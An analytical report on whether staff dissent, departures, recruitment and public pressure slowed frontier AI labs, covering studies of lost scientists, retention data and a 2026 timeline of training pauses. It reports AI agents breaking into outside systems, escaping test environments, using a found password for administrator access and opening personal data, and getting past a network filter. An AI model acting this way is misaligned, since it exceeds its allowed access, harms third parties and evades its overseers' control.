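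He compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, including company policies, staff statements and press reports. For each company he recorded what ethics structures existed, whether they could change decisions, how strong competition was, whether staff could escalate concerns, and whether oversight kept its influence. He concludes that oversight was more visible than powerful at all four. His Google case includes the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whose dismissals he cites as a test of the company's tolerance for dissent. Google has said that Gebru resigned. A dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models led to her departure in 2020, and Google went on to build such models at much greater scale.

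The study cannot show that competition caused the weakness. Frimpong chose only companies under strong competitive pressure that also had a documented controversy, so he cannot compare them with companies that faced less pressure or had no controversy. He admits that evidence of conflict is less visible at Microsoft, yet he treats it as a case of the same problem. He acknowledges that he worked alone and did no interviews. An ethics team that quietly persuaded a manager to drop a project would leave no public record, so the method tends to miss cases where oversight worked. The findings are most useful as a list of ways a formal veto can fail.

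*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, a position paper by Sydney Reis with no new data, is more hopeful about what employees can do. Reis notes that scholars have paid little attention to AI researchers as activists because the researchers' skills and mobility seem to give them little reason to resist. She counters with cases of resistance, including the protests over Maven and a letter in which Google and Amazon workers objected to the Israeli contract. She also draws on the theory of critical mass, which holds that collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to get going.

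These cases show that AI workers sometimes organise and occasionally win, but not that they could slow a training run. Critical mass theory also doesn't specify how many people that would take. About 4,000 signatures ended Google's part in Maven, while 740 reversed a board decision at OpenAI. The 740 had more effect because they were nearly all of OpenAI's staff and threatened to leave together.

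### Whether labs cite dissent as a reason

No lab has publicly attributed any of the main delays of 2026 to staff dissent. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on the Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, as saying that OpenAI researchers had a lot of real concern. Shipper does not work at OpenAI, and his remark does not show that the concern affected the decision to pause.

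The closest case to a delay attributed to staff dissent is OpenAI's halt to the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, but only in one line of a timeline. According to KTVU, OpenAI's own explanation was that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. Reporting that a model oversteps its authority is part of a researcher's job, and it becomes dissent only if managers want to go ahead anyway. Nothing in KTVU's account indicates that OpenAI's managers did.

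Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's training delay, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), also does not mention staff objections. He wrote that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment between the model's behaviour and what people intend. The leak to Axios cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its stock-market filing of 26 October, four weeks before the Axios report (Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

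Private argument by staff could still have contributed. Managers have reasons not to credit it, since admitting that they gave way to staff invites further demands, while announcing a higher safety standard makes the company look responsible. Staff pressure was visible in the November 2023 letter because its signatories wanted everyone to see it. If a few senior researchers persuaded Anthropic to wait, the evidence would be memos and meeting notes from before the decision showing that managers had planned to start in November and that staff objected.

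## Researcher departures and recruitment

Employees who lose an argument with their managers can resign. Their lab then loses their skill, and colleagues who relied on them lose time reorganising. A resignation can also alarm the public and lawmakers. But a researcher who joins another lab takes her knowledge with her and may speed that lab up by as much as she slowed the first one. The effect on frontier development therefore depends heavily on where she goes next.

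### Evidence from other sciences

People often leave projects that are already in trouble, so a slowdown after a resignation does not show that the resignation caused it. Economists have therefore studied losses of scientists that were unrelated to how the research was going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. It traced 5,267 of their co-authors at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had not died.

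After a scientist died, their co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8%, measured by the number of papers, with more weight given to those in widely cited journals. The fall took three to four years to become statistically significant, and the co-authors' output never recovered. Close or recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than occasional ones, so disrupted teams cannot explain the whole effect. Co-authors who worked on topics similar to the scientist's lost more than others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the survivors had lost a source of ideas. Other groups may gain from such a loss, and MIT News quotes the economists' suggestion that another group "might expand to slowly take its place".

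*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars, which removed about 14% of physicists, 13% of chemists and 18% of mathematicians from German universities in 1933 and 1934. Waldinger followed the scientists who remained at all 33 universities from 1925 to 1938 and compared departments that had lost people with those that had not. Scientists who lost colleagues in their own department became no less productive, even when the colleagues shared their speciality. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), adds that this was true even when the dismissed colleagues were of very high quality.

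Physicists who lost a co-author of average quality became about 13% less productive, and chemists became 16.5% less productive. This happened only if they had worked together in the previous four years, whereas Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's death reduced the productivity even of co-authors who had not written with that scientist for many years.

When researchers leave, their department still loses their work. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* compared the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with Allied bombing of university buildings. He found that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings, and the effects lasted longer.

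### How far the evidence applies to AI labs

The life scientists who died had an average of 47 co-authors each, so an 8% fall in those co-authors' output equals the work of about four researchers. In a lab with 2,000 research staff, that is 0.2% of the total, or less than a day of the lab's work each year. The effect also took three or four years to appear, and frontier labs replace their models several times in that period.

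However, one researcher's ideas can spread much further in an AI lab than in a medical school. A professor's insight mainly helps people working on the same topic, while a better training method improves the lab's whole next model. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an idea that makes training 5% more efficient equals about 16 days of progress. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so labs evidently believe that a few people have such ideas.

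Other differences make departures less damaging to AI labs. German universities could not fill most of the vacant posts quickly, but a frontier lab can recruit from its rivals within weeks. A researcher who resigns also leaves behind code, experiment records and colleagues who know her methods. AI systems may take over much of her work, unless her value lay in judgement they lack. Neither historical study can provide evidence on that possibility.

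Fast-growing labs may also depend more on their senior staff. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that department quality mattered a great deal for PhD students but not for professors. A lab that has more than doubled in a year has many new employees who are still learning from others.

### Four groups of departures

The table compares the lab's models before and after four groups of departures. Not everyone in it left over safety.

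| Who left | Main work | Model before | Next notable model | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, from OpenAI, 2020–21 | Mostly capability, some safety and policy | GPT-3, mid-2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Founded Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, from OpenAI, May 2024 | Sutskever both, Leike safety | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | Safe Superintelligence; Anthropic |
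| Mira Murati and about 20 others, from OpenAI, from September 2024 | Mostly capability | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | o1, 17 December 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic, September 2026 | Capability | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | Plans to join a nonprofit |

Labs plan models many months ahead, so the first release after a resignation can show only that work already under way continued.

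Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several people who had helped create GPT-3. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* notes that they cited governance concerns when they left. Their departures were more likely than most to slow a lab. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 33 months after GPT-3, compared with 16 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But GPT-4 also needed far more computing power, and OpenAI spent seven months testing and refining it after training. The departures may have contributed to the longer wait, but release dates alone are not enough to measure their effect.

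Researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, another frontier lab. It has directly advanced the public frontier only modestly since reasoning models appeared. Anthropic set one of the thirteen records on the Epoch index between September 2024 and June 2026, by 0.8 points, and OpenAI matched that score within days. The founders probably affected the pace more by giving OpenAI a strong rival, but nobody has measured that effect.

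In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, that his team had struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share.

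Ending the Superalignment project may have helped OpenAI's capability work slightly. OpenAI had promised the project 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023. If its compute tripled over the next year, that share would have been about 7% of the 2024 total, equal to about three weeks of growth. Two weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, OpenAI announced a board safety committee and said it had begun training its next frontier model. Leike continued his safety research at Anthropic, so the knowledge he took to a rival was mostly about safety.

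Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to put safety first. Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also left and later founded Thinking Machines, but she is a less clear case of dissent. She left amicably, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*, although the timing raised questions about whether she disagreed with organisational changes. OpenAI continued to set records after both departures.

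Investors put large sums into start-ups led by researchers who had left OpenAI. Verdict reports that Safe Superintelligence reached a $32 billion valuation by April 2025 without releasing a product. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before launching its first product, a tool for adapting existing models. Neither company produced any of the thirteen records. These start-ups may therefore have slowed frontier development a little by taking skilled people away from labs with far more chips.

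But many of those people did not stay away. Daniel Gross, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, moved to Meta in 2025. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Frontier development therefore lost her skills only temporarily.

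Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and left before his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Leaving before they vested makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Mint also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would as the pressure to win increased.

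Coxon's departure drew much more public attention than most. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Four days after the posts, Amodei published the first of his essays on slowing the frontier. A three-step policy plan takes time to prepare, so Coxon may have influenced the essay's timing more than its content.

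The warning did not deter investors, and in November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation ever. Coxon protested outside its headquarters that week, and The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) quotes him as saying that only political action will slow the labs. If he joins a nonprofit, as he plans, he will no longer contribute to capability work. Nobody is likely to detect the effect of losing one researcher, because Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run until at least January 2027, and a delay that long would hide it.

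Other well-known departures were even less directly connected to training. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. When safety researchers leave, a lab may even speed up, because the people most likely to object to a training run have gone.

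### Retention and hiring by lab

Labs do not publish departure figures, so outsiders rely on data firms that collect public career records. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives retention figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, for people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports data from Zeki, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

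| Lab | Still employed after two years | Hires per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not given |

The hires-per-departure figure for DeepMind is from the third quarter of 2026, and the others are from 2025. All four labs were hiring researchers faster than they lost them, so departures slowed the growth of their research staffs but did not reverse it.

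A fast-growing lab has a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff leave as often as anyone else's, but the growth rates allow a rough correction. At Anthropic's growth rate of 152% and 22 hires per departure, a lab of 1,000 people would add a net 1,520 and lose about 72, or 7% of its original staff. The same calculation gives about 21% for OpenAI. These figures are approximate because the growth rates and ratios cover different periods, but Anthropic still appears to retain its staff better.

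SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. If these figures compare numbers of moves, they partly reflect size, because a larger lab has more people who could leave. SignalFire expected some imbalance with DeepMind, because Anthropic is a fashionable start-up and DeepMind has a large, long-serving staff.

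Most people who leave DeepMind continue to do frontier work. According to Zeki, 60% of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%). Five current and former employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, poor morale and frustration that Google was behind in the AI race. None of these reasons is an objection to the pace of development.

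DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so it was gaining specialists in language models and related systems overall, even though they made up a larger share of leavers (19.2%) than of recruits (15.6%). Zeki cites that difference in describing DeepMind as losing ground in language models.

Google lost several of its most prominent researchers in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found a company. In October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on a new version of a widely used benchmark index, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #192*. The departures at least did not stop Google from finishing a strong model, but outsiders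 could not yet use it, and Google had probably done much of the work before the researchers left.

Researchers who move between labs also carry ideas that the labs no longer publish. DeepMind has tightened its review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some of them, which Zeki's researchers think may have driven people away. Companies sometimes go to court over what their former staff know. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI extracted confidential information from job candidates. A move that spreads a good method to a second lab can advance the frontier even though it sets back the first.

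### Recruitment as pressure

Safety-minded researchers can influence a lab by refusing to join it. Amodei says companies take more interest in a competitor's responsible practice once they hear that they lost recruits because of it. He encourages this by asking people who accept Anthropic's offers to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He calls the result a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions.

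Amodei gives no example of a company that changed a practice for this reason, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic improves the industry. His account has some independent support. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Leike's move to Anthropic and the figures on movement between labs also fit the account, though pay and shares could explain the figures too. Axios reports that Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

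Safety frameworks are the best-known example of labs copying Anthropic, which published rules in September 2023 for adding safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so recruitment was not the only pressure on the labs.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised the same within days. OpenAI followed too quickly for reports from disappointed recruiters to have caused its decision. It was more likely competing publicly to look responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the commitments excellent but says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised.

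Recruitment pressure probably works best for practices that cost little. If a lab loses ten good candidates a year because it lacks some safety practice, and it values each at $10 million, it should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on that practice. Outside evaluators might cost much less than that. Delaying its main model by six weeks might cost a billion dollars in sales, which is too much to justify for ten candidates.

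The changes that OpenAI staff claim credit for affected the company's lobbying, not its training schedule. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers, and it has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to how quickly its technology is advancing, while other sources credit the wider political backlash.

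Researchers' influence over labs may not last. Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of building models. A lab that needs fewer human researchers will have less reason to care what they think of its safety practices.

Some candidates may also praise Anthropic's practices mainly to get the job, as Mowshowitz suspects. Rivals could check how much recruits care about such practices by asking candidates who rejected their offers and joined another company, since those people had no reason to impress Anthropic.

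Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to have this influence. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz concludes that a company in second place could pull its rivals towards better practices. On that view, Anthropic could slow down and keep much of its influence over recruits.

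## Training pauses and release delays in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each held back a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed some of their training. These delays are more direct evidence than a letter or a resignation, because the companies announced them and usually gave a reason, mostly something the models had done or might do. No company cited public pressure, though it may have affected how long a lab stopped.

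### The four-month hold on Claude Mythos

Anthropic's longest delay was in releasing a finished model, Claude Mythos. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter that doubts the labs' safety announcements. In April Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group got access to it the same day.

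Capability work does not appear to have slowed during the four-month hold. METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed over a period that included it. Anthropic delayed selling the model but could still use it internally.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which cites the company's share prospectus. Postponing pretraining costs a lab much less in the short run than delaying a release, because the model would not have reached customers for months anyway.

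### Stops after the summer break-ins

Between late July and mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another organisation's systems, according to KTVU. The companies responded differently.

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

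According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days after that run restarted. The two August stops probably overlapped, and if they overlapped completely, OpenAI lost two weeks. The hold on the largest run lasted 39 days if it began on 20 July.

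Anthropic's training pauses followed an error in its own testing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four models that escaped their test environments and reached live computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. The environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In one session, an early version of a model was working on an impossible task when it found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then changed settings and opened someone's personal data.

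Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks. Reinforcement learning in other environments could continue, so only part of one training stage stopped.

Meta's Muse model broke into another company's systems while an outside firm was testing the model's security. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that AI companies did not need to slow down together.

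Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Similar incidents led to training pauses at two other labs, but no pause is publicly known at Google or Meta. The incidents differed in severity, but managers evidently had some choice about how to respond, and pressure could have affected that choice.

### OpenAI's September pause

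On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Lotz also attributes the pause to this incident, but the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), linked it to incidents during the summer.

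The announcement is ambiguous. Journalists understood it as a halt to all training of the latest models. But if "with tool-use" applies to training as well as to inference, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, which involves no tools.

OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about eight weeks after the pause began, so it must have let at least that model use tools again by then. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, says OpenAI's autumn slowdown lasted about as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. He gives no source, but six weeks is within the possible range.

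In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra instead, two to six weeks after the planned date.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026). Mowshowitz wrote in late October that the model was still in its evaluation period. Google may have restricted access to allow for safety testing or because it lacked the chips to serve customers.

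### Amodei's two essays and the November delay

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second, which he drew from the Hugging Face attack, was that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it disregarded its instructions just as much. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

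Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the plan did not require Anthropic to postpone a training run.

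Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying their risks. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By his account, he changed his mind because the models changed, not because of the 2023 letter. But his phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from the statement that he and staff across the industry had signed in July, so the staff campaign at least gave him language for his case.

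In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done on its own. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November and would now wait until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. He wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted by StanislavKrym.

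That denial covers only incidents at Anthropic. In September, Amodei had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If Anthropic followed this advice, an incident at OpenAI contributed to the delay.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In September he estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is only 6% to 12% of that time.

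Amodei said Anthropic's six-week delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### The October prospectus

Investors had learned of the delay five weeks earlier from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. In the section on business risks, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of its weights. It warned that such precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't have the same limits, a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company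 also warned of a possible effect on revenue growth.

Anthropic also warned investors of the opposite danger, that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Yet Mowshowitz reads the same filing as saying that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement and that it will lose to its rivals without it. If that reading is right, Anthropic has a strong reason to keep any delay short.

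The prospectus and the November essay probably describe the same delay. Both accounts concern pretraining of a new base model and give weight security as a main purpose, and "more than a month" is consistent with "at least six weeks". If the delays were separate, Anthropic's training delays would be at least a month longer than the totals below.

The prospectus also shows that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Outside shareholders therefore could not have outvoted them to demand faster training, and could object only by selling their shares. Anthropic could also afford to wait. According to Mowshowitz, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it raised another $81 billion in its IPO.

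### Adding up the delays

The table also includes a Tech Trenches report that Anthropic is keeping some newer models from general release until it improves its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests.

| Lab | What stopped | When | Length | Stated trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | February to June | About four months | Danger to the public | Tech Trenches |
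| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Summer | Several weeks | Models reached live outside systems | NDTV |
| OpenAI | Internal Astra work that did not meet new controls | From 7 August | Under four weeks before release began | Possible critical cyber capability | Reuters |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | August | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack | Axios |
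| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 10 to 39 days | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Disclosed in September | Not given | Safety and security concerns | ETV Bharat |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | From 20 September | One to eight weeks | Agent gained unauthorised internet access | Lotz |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Two to six weeks until its successor | Unauthorised behaviour | KTVU |
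| Google | General access to Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September | At least four weeks | Evaluation period | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | In force in November | Open | Misuse | Tech Trenches |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | Higher standard of security and alignment | StanislavKrym |

Only five of the eleven delays affected training. Those at OpenAI total 21 to 95 days, or 6% to 26% of the year. The total is 21 days if the August stops overlapped completely and the September pause lasted a week. It is 95 days if the August hold began on 20 July and the September pause lasted until mid-November.

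Anthropic's training delays total between 42 and 96 days, or 12% to 26% of the year. The lower figure counts only the six-week postponement, a few days of which may fall in January. The upper figure assumes that pretraining would have started on 1 November and adds five weeks for the summer pause. Much of the postponement had not yet happened on 30 November, so both figures include planned days.

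No training delays are on record at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. If all five labs count equally, they lost between 63 and 191 of their 1,825 combined days, or 3% to 10% of their training time. This estimate is too high because it counts every partial stop as a complete one. If the paused work made up half of each lab's capability work on average, the loss would be 2% to 5%.

Most of the paused work has resumed. OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August and released a new flagship model in November. Anthropic released successors to Mythos in June and November, but its next pretraining run remains on hold.

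### Whether outsiders can believe the dates

The newsletter Tech Trenches makes the strongest case for doubting the November delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The newsletter also objects that the company presented the same delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. Many of Anthropic's safety announcements have come close to a product launch or a fundraising round, though the writer concedes that he cannot prove the timing was deliberate.

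He does believe that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That makes the October disclosure the best evidence that the delay is real and that Anthropic didn't invent it for the November essay, but the disclosure doesn't show how firm the original date was.

The newsletter also complains that products kept arriving on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the flotation. These releases are weak evidence against a training delay. The model behind Fable 5.2 had finished training by September, so a postponement in November could not have affected it. Customers will see any effect during 2027.

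Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raises the stronger objection that Anthropic may simply have finished pretraining one set of models, turned to post-training as labs normally do, and described this as a pause. The dates are consistent with this, since METR learned that Anthropic's Model 4 finished training in September or October, just before the next pretraining run was due. A company with a new base model can spend months improving it and lose little by waiting for the next one.

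Other commenters thought such a deception unlikely. Jacob Young expected an employee to expose it, and Afterimage argued that Anthropic would lose public trust for a very small gain. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question by checking the chip reservations for November, if they had the full access that Anthropic promised them. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the labs' wish to protect their intellectual property has hindered such access.

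OpenAI's dates are equally hard to check. The company has a reason to make its pauses look thorough, and its own wording left the scope of the September pause unclear. Its incidents are better documented because outside organisations investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### Staff, computing clusters and the 14-day wait

Anthropic is also moving staff out of capability work, which could slow the company for longer than the six-week delay. Citing Amodei's essay, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the dozens of staff who have already moved came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and will work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely. More than 100 people are now moving, including several senior leaders of the teams that build the models.

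Mowshowitz says Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so if 150 people move in all, that is about 3% of the company. They would be a larger share of its capability researchers, but Anthropic has not published how many it has. If there are 1,500, a tenth of them would leave capability work. Better algorithms supply only about two-fifths of a lab's yearly progress, so losing a tenth of that part would put Anthropic behind by about 4% of a year, or some two weeks. The actual delay is probably shorter, because some of the people who moved had worked on inference, which mostly serves customers, and Claude now does part of the research.

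Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this number was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, rivals have similar security work to do, but no other lab has announced a training delay for it.

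The restricted clusters still train and run frontier models, so restricting them is not the same as moving compute to safety research. Nolan's report gives staff numbers but no share of chips. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses the chips, so it has a strong incentive to use idle ones for experiments or customers. Mathur also reports that Anthropic now assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. That check could slow every later model a little, long after January.

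Lotz reports that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before developers use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.

Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the delay to research depends on how much better the new one is. If each new model makes research 10% faster than its predecessor, a 14-day wait sets research back about 1.4 days per model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back six to nine. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training a month or two apart, so under the longer wait a newer model would often be ready before the company could use the previous one.

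Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and that Amodei does not say whether anyone will check. A researcher who uses the new model to study how training goes wrong may also learn how to train the next one better.

### What caused the delays

The sum of the recorded training delays is an upper limit on how much of that lost time came from pressure, because some of the delays would have happened without it and the labs recovered part of the time through other work. The limit does not cover delays that labs never disclosed, including any caused by managers quietly putting off plans to avoid a protest.

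Security incidents account for most of OpenAI's total. OpenAI stopped training in August and September, each time after its agents had got outside their limits. An engineer who knows that agents in a training run can reach the internet has a reason to stop the run even if the press never finds out. But incidents also create public pressure. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that pressure on the industry had mounted in recent months as models appeared to evade human instructions. A lab that expects hearings and press coverage may wait longer to restart training, and OpenAI's published reasons would look the same whether or not public pressure had lengthened its pauses.

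Capability thresholds explain the pause in internal Astra work, and a similar judgement about danger explains the hold on Mythos. Public pressure in 2023 may have contributed indirectly to the 2026 pause, if the British government's request for safety policies that year helped to bring about OpenAI's framework.

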